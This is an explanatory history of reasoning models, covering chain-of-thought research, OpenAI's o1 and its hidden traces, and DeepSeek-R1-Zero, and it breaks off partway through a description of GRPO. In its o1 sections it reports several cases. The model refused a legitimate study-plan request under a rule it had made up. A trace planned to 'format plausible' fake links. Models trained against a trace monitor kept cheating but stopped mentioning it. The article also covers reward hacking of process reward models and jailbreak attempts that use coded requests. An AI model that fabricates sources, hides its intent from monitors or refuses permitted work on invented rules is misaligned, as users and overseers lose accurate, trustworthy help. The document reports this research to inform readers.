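# Reasoning models from OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ to 2026: how thinking traces were trained, shown and hidden

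## Step-by-step reasoning in language models before o1, 2021 to 2024

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or simply thinking. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the other large AI companies followed within months. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and a few universities had already worked out how to get a language model to write out steps, how to train on those steps and how to score them. They had also run into most of the difficulties that came up again later.

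### Tokens, training and the limits of one pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Common words are usually one token and rare words several. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, then software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. It may follow a maths problem with a solution or with another problem, because textbooks contain both.

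Further training makes the model more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable, token by token, so the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score can come from people, from a second model that predicts their judgement (a reward model), or from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final number with a known answer. A score from a mechanical check is called a verifiable reward.

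Written steps help a language model because they let it do more computation in sequence before it answers. These models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers, and each new token takes one pass through the stack. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that this limits a model on any problem that needs many operations in sequence, because a model that must answer at once has the same number of layers for a ten-digit sum as for a one-digit one. Each token of working adds another pass, and each pass can read everything already written, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. A network with 80 layers puts the problem through 80 layers if it answers immediately, but if it writes 200 tokens first, the chain of dependent operations can run through about 16,000.

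### Scratchpads and chains of thought

Nye and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text followed the schoolbook method: add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1; add 2, 5 and the carried 1, write 8; answer 86. They fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits and tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums, while the accuracy of models with one rose steadily with model size. On evaluating polynomials, using a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters from 31.8% to 50.7%.

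Scratchpads did not always help. When the same researchers trained models to predict the output of real Python programs using only 374 training tasks, the version with a scratchpad got 5% right and the version that answered directly got 10%. Someone also had to design the steps for each new kind of task.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to reason step by step without training them to do so. Users of large models already put a few solved examples in the prompt, a practice called few-shot prompting. The Google team wrote eight examples with a few sentences of working before each answer, and the models then wrote out working before their own answers. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps, that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had published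 at OpenAI with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the test problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with examples that included the working. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the problem set and combined with a verifier, a second model that picked the most promising of many candidate solutions.

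Small models gained nothing. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM slipped from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the steps that small models wrote were fluent and illogical.

In the same paper, Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the improvement. They prompted LaMDA, an earlier Google model, to write a row of dots as long as the equation that the problem required. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems, against 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked steps. When the steps came after the answer, it solved 6.1%. Both the content of the steps and their place before the answer therefore mattered, at least in a model not trained to use dots.

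Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could reason step by step without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, then fed the whole text back with a second prompt to get the final answer. With this method, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples still did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%.

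Some of the other gains in the paper depend on the phrase used to draw out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, the plain prompt scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with another, while the step-by-step prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3%. The same change of phrase barely affected the GSM8K result. Kojima and colleagues took their results as a hint that the model already had the ability to reason and that the prompt brought it out. This idea returned in 2025 in arguments over what reinforcement learning adds.

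### Many attempts, and how to score them

A language model can produce many different traces for the same question if each token is chosen with some randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 traces per question, ignored the working and took the most common final answer. This majority vote raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without any additional training. They argued that sound traces tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken traces tend to reach different answers. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the trace did no better, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to good and bad traces.

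The method uses 40 times as much computation, an early example of what people now call test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. It needs short answers that clearly match or differ, so it can't take a vote among proofs or essays. It also fails when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

After this, "accuracy" could mean several things. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right with one attempt, and testers often average it over many runs to reduce noise. Majority vote counts a problem as solved if the most common of many answers is right. A third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 40 of 100 attempts, and no wrong answer appears more than ten times. Its pass@1 is 40%, but majority vote counts the problem as solved. If 50 of the attempts instead agree on one wrong answer,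 pass@1 is still 40%, but the majority-vote score is zero. Comparing one company's pass@1 with another's majority vote is therefore close to meaningless.

By 2024 the best models solved more than nine in ten GSM8K problems, and companies moved to harder tests. Three recur in nearly every later announcement:

- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour paper of 15 problems for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking trivial and guessing almost useless. The organisers set two papers a year, so a model's score usually rests on 15 or 30 problems, and a single problem moves it by 6.7 or 3.3 percentage points. The problems and solutions go online soon after the exam, where they can end up in training data.
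- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were working towards doctorates. Its makers kept questions that other experts in the field answered correctly and that most skilled outsiders got wrong even with the web to hand. There are four options, so blind guessing yields 25%.
- Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests and rates its contestants much as chess players are rated: a lead of 400 points means that the stronger contestant should come out ahead about ten times in eleven. Testers give a model problems from past contests and estimate the rating that a person with the same results would hold. That estimate depends on choices such as how many submissions the model may make.

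### STaR and the lucky trace

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The next step was to train models on reasoning traces, but while many datasets had questions with answers, few included the reasoning in between. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write its own training data. Their loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner, works as follows.

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write a trace and an answer for every question in the dataset.
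2. Keep the traces whose final answer matches the known one and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and have it write a trace that leads there. Keep the ones that succeed, and delete the hint from the record, as if the model had managed alone.
4. Fine-tune on everything kept, starting again each time from the original model so that it does not overfit.
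5. Return to the first step with the new model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Without the hints in step 3 the loop stalls, because questions that the model cannot solve never contribute anything to its training.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write $x_i$ for a question, $y_i$ for its known answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the trace and answer that the model $M$ samples. The direction in which to adjust the parameters, if one wants more reward, is

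$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum, just as the filter in step 2 removes them. The remaining terms make every token of the successful traces more probable.

STaR tested its training loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the resulting model scored 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly scored 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, the loop raised the score to only 10.7%, from 5.8% for direct answering, and hints containing the correct answer added almost nothing. The starting model must already get some answers right, so the loop failed with the older, smaller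 GPT-2 even on simple addition.

The weak point is step 2, which checks the answer but not the reasoning. Wei and colleagues had printed an example, a LaMDA trace for a problem about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. One third go swimming, another third go into a cave to eat, and the problem asks how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that 12 penguins swim and 12 go into the cave, then gave the answer as 12. That is correct, since 36 − 12 − 12 = 12, but the trace doesn't include the subtraction. LaMDA seems to have repeated the last number it had written. A STaR filter would keep this trace, and fine-tuning on it would make the same shortcut slightly more likely. If each third were a quarter, 18 penguins would remain, but the shortcut would give 9.

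How often a model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA traces with correct GSM8K answers and found one or two such cases (their main text and appendix disagree). GSM8K answers are free-form numbers, which are hard to guess. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess is right one time in five, and the STaR experiments on that dataset produced many right answers with bad arguments. When more traces were collected by sampling with more randomness, more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were weaker.

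In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had people check the steps in models' reasoning. When a 70-billion-parameter model trained in the STaR manner got a GSM8K problem right, its trace contained at least one wrong step 19.8% of the time. For a model fine-tuned on solutions written by people the figure was 11.4%, although the two gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate (23.5% and 22.3%). The trace figures are rough, since the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must object to a step and 31.7% if one objection is enough. Still, two models with almost equal scores may differ a good deal in how they reach their answers. *EpiCaR* (2026) later reported that STaR-style training also often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

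### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An obvious remedy is to score the reasoning too. A process reward scores each step, while an outcome reward scores only the final answer. No program at the time could check a sentence of ordinary reasoning, so researchers trained reward models to do this. An outcome reward model learns to predict from a solution's text whether its final answer is right, and a process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether each step is right.

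Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models on GSM8K and found little difference. They sampled 96 solutions per problem and used each reward model to choose among them. With the outcome model, 14.8% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with the process model. Among solutions with correct answers, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively contained wrong steps. The outcome model's predictions matched the human labels for steps better than the answer labels it was trained on. On easy arithmetic, recognising a sound step may be the easiest way to predict a right answer. The researchers warned that the effect might be specific to the dataset, and they had fewer than 10,000 step labels.

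In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison with about eighty times as many labels and harder problems, taken from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A fixed model wrote solutions one step to a line, and people marked each step as right, wrong or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting effort on obvious failures, the team mostly showed the labelers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. The score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so one bad step could lower it sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08.

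For the test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held out from training, and each method had to choose one.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process reward model's advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The comparison was imperfect because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of humans, and step labels again gave better results. This is good evidence that, on hard problems, training with step labels produces a reward model that is better at evaluating finished solutions.

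The OpenAI team never used the process reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is not evidence that process reward models are better for training. Training is a much harsher test, because a reward model is a learned approximation with errors, and reinforcement learning pushes the other model towards whatever scores well, including whatever the reward model scores well by mistake. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the result as reward hacking, in which scores rise without better reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checking final answers mechanically had removed a scorer that a model could exploit, and that a process reward model brings one back at the level of steps.

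Labeling individual reasoning steps was also expensive. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, describes a cheaper method in which a model completes the solution many times from an intermediate step, and the step is rated by how often the completions reach the known answer. But completions can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer despite other errors, so faulty reasoning can still get a high rating.

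*Let's Verify Step by Step* appeared in May 2023. At about the same time, another OpenAI project, called RLSlow, was getting results that the company did not publish. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalled in *An Alien Mind* that these mid-2023 results were the first to make the researchers confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models, so that pretrained models would form their own chains of thought. Pachocki and a colleague, whom the essay calls only Szymon, spent that night at the office. By his account, they were thinking less about benchmarks or products than about the prospect of seeing machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and about how to alert other people to it. This is an insider's recollection from three years later, and it gives no scores and does not describe the tasks or the reward. People outside OpenAI could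 not try a model trained this way until o1 came out in September 2024.

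## OpenAI o1: reinforcement learning and a hidden trace, September to December 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which was smaller and faster. The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also reported scores for a stronger model, o1, which OpenAI did not release until December. Most of the post's headline scores are for o1.

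### What OpenAI disclosed about the training, and what it withheld

In its brief description of the training, OpenAI said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its reasoning trace productively. The model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into easier ones, and to try a different approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI called the process highly data-efficient but did not say how many problems it took.

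The only quantitative disclosure was a pair of plots. Both have pass@1 on AIME on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis of one is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and that of the other is the compute spent while answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and accuracy rises along them roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log C$$

Here $C$ is the compute, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the next 20 points need another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original amount. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100%.

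OpenAI's second plot shows pass@1 rather than a majority vote, so the improvement came within single attempts, presumably from longer traces. OpenAI put no numbers on either compute axis, so nobody outside the company could work out how much compute a percentage point required.

OpenAI did not name the algorithm, give the model's size, or say whether supervised fine-tuning on example traces came first. In the system card, a safety report released at launch, OpenAI (2024) described the training data in terms that would fit almost any large language model of the time: public datasets (including "reasoning data" and scientific literature), paywalled and specialist material from partners, and datasets built in-house.

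The most important detail OpenAI left out was how it rewarded o1 during training. Earlier work at OpenAI and DeepMind had left open whether to score only final answers or every step, and OpenAI did not say which it had done. The launch post mentions a "learned scoring function", but only as a way to choose among finished solutions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, described the training of such models as a search for traces that make a high-reward answer most likely. That sounds like scoring only final answers, though it leaves open how OpenAI scored answers that no program can check.

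Outsiders guessed at the details of o1's training. Qingke Lab's *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* (2024), a long Chinese analysis, centred on self-play, in which a model improves by competing with itself. A journalist's account, Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, focused on maths and programming, where software can check answers and often generate new problems.

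The same article explains why reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct itself when imitation does not. Its example is a network that learned a racing game by copying a competent driver. The driver hardly ever left the middle of the track, so the network didn't learn how to get back there, and its small errors grew until it drove off the road. Written solutions to maths problems have the same gap, because people usually leave out their false starts. If a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each of 50 steps and can't recover from errors, it reaches the right answer about 36% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. In some of these it makes an error and then corrects it, and rewarding the final answer makes the correction more likely, along with everything else in the trace.

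### A raw trace: the strawberry cipher

The launch post included several raw traces from o1-preview, which gave people outside OpenAI their first look at what the training had produced. The best-known trace is for a cipher task, in which the model has to decode a phrase using one example, "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx", which decodes to "Think step by step". GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time, split the text at its spaces and then asked for more rules.

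o1-preview counted letters. The first coded word has ten and "Think" has five, so each letter of the solution probably comes from a pair. The model then looked for an operation that would turn "oy" into T, the 20th letter of the alphabet. It tried subtracting the positions of the two letters, 25 − 15 = 10, and rejected that. After several other ideas it tried the average, (15 + 25)/2 = 20, which works. The next pair, "fj", gives (6 + 10)/2 = 8, which is H. The same rule turns the second phrase into "There are three R's in strawberry", a joke about a counting question that earlier models were known for getting wrong.

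*What Does O1's Thought Look Like?*, an analysis by the Shanghai research lab GAIR, counted 8,915 tokens in this trace, over 668 lines averaging about four words each. The word "Alternatively" occurs 21 times and "Wait" 13 times. The trace for a programming task is shorter, at 3,259 tokens. In a maths example, the model starts a sentence that depends on the degree of a polynomial, breaks off because it hasn't worked out the degree yet, and works it out before going on. An older model would more likely have finished the sentence with a made-up number.

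These traces look very different from the few tidy sentences that Wei and colleagues put in their prompts in 2022. But OpenAI chose the examples, so they don't show how often the model backtracks or how often the backtracking is useless.

### The scores and how OpenAI obtained them

OpenAI reported several protocols side by side, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the training from the effect of extra attempts.

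| Test and protocol | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024, best of 1,000 by learned score | not given | not given | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces rating, up to 10 submissions | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

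All the figures except the 93% come from OpenAI's appendix. In the main text, GPT-4o's AIME score is 12%, or 1.8 of 15 problems. OpenAI did not explain why this differs from the appendix.

With one attempt per problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 AIME problems. Majority vote over 64 attempts raised this by 1.4 to 12.5, and using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it by another 1.4 to 13.9. o1's single-attempt average was more than nine problems higher than GPT-4o's, so the improvement does not depend on sampling multiple attempts.

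OpenAI's post opens by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a mathematics exam. That ranking rests on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which took a thousand attempts at every problem, while a student gets one. OpenAI also ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute unless it noted otherwise. The model that customers could use in September was o1-preview, which scored 44.6% with one attempt per problem.

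On GPQA Diamond, majority voting added 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 5.0 for o1-preview but only 0.7 for o1, or about one of the test's 198 questions. This suggests that when o1 got a question wrong, it mostly got it wrong the same way each time. In biology, voting lowered its score from 69.2% to 68.4%. o1's gains over GPT-4o varied a lot by subject. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 92.8% in physics to GPT-4o's 59.5%, and 64.7% in chemistry to GPT-4o's 40.2%, but only 69.2% in biology to GPT-4o's 61.6%. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the same questions and found that o1 did better. It added that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

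The Codeforces ratings come from simulated contests. Under the rating formula, a model with o1's 865-point lead would finish ahead of GPT-4o about 145 times in 146.

OpenAI trained o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. This version reached a Codeforces rating of 1,807. At the olympiad, it had ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem, as the human contestants did. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit using the public test cases, test cases the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. OpenAI estimated that submitting 50 candidates picked at random would have scored 156.

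OpenAI then allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, and the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any method of selecting programs. The model could evidently write programs good enough for gold but could not identify them among its attempts. The contest's own marking identified them instead, so the 362 is closer to pass@k than to a contest result like the 213.

Results outside exams were more mixed. OpenAI's human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing tasks. In Understanding AI's tests, the o1 models could track marbles moving between jars for up to 200 steps, while GPT-4o managed about 50. But in a chess position where a pawn could take the opponent's queen, GPT-4o found the capture and o1-preview proposed an illegal move. Jason Wei, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, warned at launch that strong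 AIME and GPQA results don't necessarily translate into something a user can feel.

### OpenAI's reasons for hiding the trace

OpenAI printed raw traces in the launch post but hid them in the product. It argued that if a trace is legible and faithful, meaning that it states what actually led the model to its answer, the company can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. OpenAI said this works only if the model can write freely, so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". But a trace without such training may contain things that OpenAI would not want users to see. OpenAI therefore decided not to show it, after weighing user experience, the option of monitoring and "competitive advantage".

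The first premise has held up well. When Baker and colleagues later rewarded a model for traces that a monitor judged innocent, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in the trace. A company that wants to monitor traces therefore has good reason not to train them to look acceptable.

OpenAI could monitor o1's raw traces without hiding them from users. Hiding them removes the pressure to clean them up that comes from user complaints and embarrassing screenshots. But OpenAI could also have shown raw traces with a warning, or given them only to developers who agreed to certain terms.

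Competitive advantage is enough to explain the whole policy, even without the monitoring rationale. Another company could collect o1's traces and fine-tune its own model on them, for far less than OpenAI had spent to produce them. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) read the phrase "competitive advantage" this way on launch day, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI hid the raw trace, offered a summary and pursued people who tried to extract the original, as a company with only this motive would.

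OpenAI acted on its monitoring argument, at least as an experiment. For the September system card, it prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's traces and answers. Deception meant knowingly giving false information or leaving out something crucial. GPT-4o checked 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts and flagged 811 of them, or 0.79%. In 389 of these, the trace contained evidence that the model knew its answer was false. In one case, a user asked for more references for brownie recipes, and the model wrote in its trace that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should "format plausible ones". Its answer, a list of links that did not exist, would not have revealed on its own that the model knew this.

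The experiment was a weak measurement. The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small test set, but OpenAI did not say how many deceptive responses it missed, so the low flag rate could mean either that the model was honest or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI continued the work and in December 2025 published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a set of tests for how well monitors can use traces.

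OpenAI was therefore probably sincere about the monitoring argument, which is a good argument for leaving the trace untrained. It also partly explains why OpenAI did not show raw traces to the public in ChatGPT. The commercial motive is a more convincing explanation for withholding them from paying developers, which the monitoring argument does little to explain.

### Summaries, bills and warnings

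In ChatGPT, another model summarised o1's trace, and users saw the summary. OpenAI trained the summariser not to produce disallowed content. In tests with harmful requests, only 0.06% of responses had such content in the summary but not in the answer. OpenAI also taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer, to partly make up for hiding the rest.

Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's API paid for the reasoning tokens as output but could not see them. According to Willison, OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 reasoning tokens for suitable prompts. OpenAI raised the output limit from 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o to 32,768 for o1-preview and 65,536 for o1-mini. A user in *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, said o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At that rate, the cipher trace would cost about 53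 cents and 25,000 tokens would cost $1.50, whether or not the reasoning was useful. The same user complained that hiding the trace kept people from seeing early on when a slow model was going wrong.

Willison was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide the trace, which he called a big step backwards. As a developer, he wanted to know how a model had arrived at its response to a complex prompt.

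OpenAI also acted against people who tried to access the trace. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* ("Strawberry" was the project's code name) that, within days of the launch, some users received emails accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatening them with loss of access to the model. Some said they had only used the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt, and others thought "reasoning" alone had triggered the warning. One recipient was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying to break the model's safeguards for research, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*.

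Developers on the forum found that asking o1 directly how it had reasoned reliably produced an error message. The filter, or another one like it, also caught harmless prompts, including a question about music theory. Landymore pointed out that the policy made work harder for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the threats disturbing in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* because they left the public to take OpenAI's good intentions on faith.

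### Deliberative alignment and the untrained trace

The launch post seemed to contradict itself. In its section on safety, OpenAI wrote that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model values. A few paragraphs later, it said that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI published the four-step method behind the first statement in *Deliberative alignment*, by Melody Guan and colleagues.

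1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no data about safety.
2. Give this model prompts that bear on safety, together with the text of the relevant OpenAI policy, and have it write traces and answers. A reward model that can also read the policy filters the results. Then delete the policy text from the record.
3. Fine-tune the model on what remains, traces included, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in the prompt.
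4. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the model's responses against the policy.

Step 2 uses the same method as STaR, in which Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint and then deleted the hint. No human has to write example traces or answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it in the trace and finds a question about untraceable payments for a pornographic website, "so the cops can't find me". It works out that the code is meant to get around the rules, checks the policy and refuses.

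The o1 models did much better than GPT-4o on safety tests. On OpenAI's harder set of disallowed requests, GPT-4o gave a safe response 71% of the time and the final o1 92%. On StrongREJECT, which scores a model against the most effective tenth of known attacks on each prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84. o1 also complied slightly more often than GPT-4o with harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it didn't achieve these results by refusing everything. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a largely critical essay, accepts the results but points out that the attacks were designed for models that don't reason about policies. It also argues that the method can teach a model to follow written rules but can't make it want the right things.

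Taken literally, the September promise is incompatible with step 3. OpenAI trained policy compliance onto the chain of thought by fine-tuning the model on traces it had selected with its policies in mind. OpenAI described the method as a mixture of process- and outcome-based supervision.

The promise may still hold if OpenAI meant only that it would not use reinforcement learning to make traces look acceptable. Fine-tuning in step 3 shows the model what reasoning about a policy looks like. It does not punish the model each time a monitor detects a bad thought, the kind of punishment that taught the model in the experiments by Baker and colleagues to hide its intentions. Whether OpenAI kept this narrower promise depends on whether the reward model in step 4 scored the trace or only the answer, which OpenAI's announcement of the method does not specify.

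Training shaped the trace more than the launch post implied. Baker, Guan and colleagues say the fine-tuning step in deliberative alignment may produce traces that are harder to monitor, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. They add that the same parameters produce both trace and answer, so training the answer to comply with a policy may also change the trace. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, argues that if the traces selected for fine-tuning don't show how the model really reached its conclusions, developers can't be sure that teaching it to imitate them reinforces the behaviour they want.

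The December system card for the full o1 contains a hint of such an effect. OpenAI (2024) ran the deception monitor again, and the share of flagged responses fell to 0.17%, or 180 responses. The card attributes them to o1-preview in one sentence and to o1 in the next, so the comparison with September is uncertain. In 91 of the 180, the model had invented a policy and then withheld information to obey it, a category that does not appear in the September results. One user had asked for help with a study plan for a university in China. The model reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI, concluded that writing the plan would be "doping", and refused without giving a reason. OpenAI did not connect these cases with deliberative alignment, but a model trained to look for a relevant rule before it answers might well invent one.

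## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned from right answers alone, January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it any example traces. DeepSeek also published the algorithm, the reward and most of the settings, details that OpenAI had withheld about o1. It described the work in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and that September in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero was more an experiment than a product, and the finished R1, released alongside it, went through several more stages of training.

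### The base model, the template and the reward

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual next step, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, because they suspected that imitating people's solutions, which often leave out the checking and second thoughts, would limit the model.

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek placed each question in a short template. The template described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the user's question and then answers it, with the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. It included no instructions on how to reason, such as to check the work or try a second approach.

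The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer (the accuracy reward) and to putting the reasoning inside its tags (the format reward). Neither part scored the content of the reasoning, so a rambling trace received the same reward as an elegant one if both ended in the right answer.

V3-Base's training text already contained a great deal of reasoning, so R1-Zero did not learn everything from right answers. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, that text was rich in maths and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added any on purpose. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. On AIME 2025, which did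 not exist when Qwen2-Math-7B came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Traces copied from earlier reasoning models therefore can't explain the improvement, though ordinary worked solutions in the training text may well have helped.

### Questions that a program can mark

DeepSeek drew its training questions from four subjects and chose them so that software could mark every answer.

| Subject | Questions | What the model had to give | How DeepSeek checked it |
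|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Comparison with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | A program or a bug fix | Running it against tests |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Comparison with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Comparison with the known answer |

The maths problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. Hidden test cases checked whether contest programs were correct and ran fast enough. The bug fixes came from real projects on GitHub. The model received a description of the fault and the faulty code, and its corrected version had to pass all the project's tests. (In the supplement's text, the 8,000 bug fixes are in addition to the 17,000 contest problems, but its table seems to include them in the 17,000.) Nearly half the science questions were in chemistry.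 The logic set mixed brain teasers from the web with generated puzzles, such as ciphers and the game of making 24 from given numbers.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. A program can compare two numbers, but a proof can take many valid forms, and one wrong step can invalidate it. The training therefore rewarded the model for reaching results, whether or not it justified them.

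Multiple-choice questions can reward lucky guesses, which was also a problem in STaR, the 2022 training loop. With four to eight options, a blind guess earns the accuracy reward between one-eighth and one-quarter of the time.

### GRPO: scoring an answer against its neighbours

In STaR, wrong answers had no influence on the training, and a right answer to an easy question counted as much as a right answer to a hard one. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares several answers to the same question, in four steps:

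1. Take a question $q$ and have the model write a group of $G$ outputs, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, each consisting of a trace and an answer. For R1-Zero, $G$ was 16.
2. Give each output $o_i$ its reward $r_i$.
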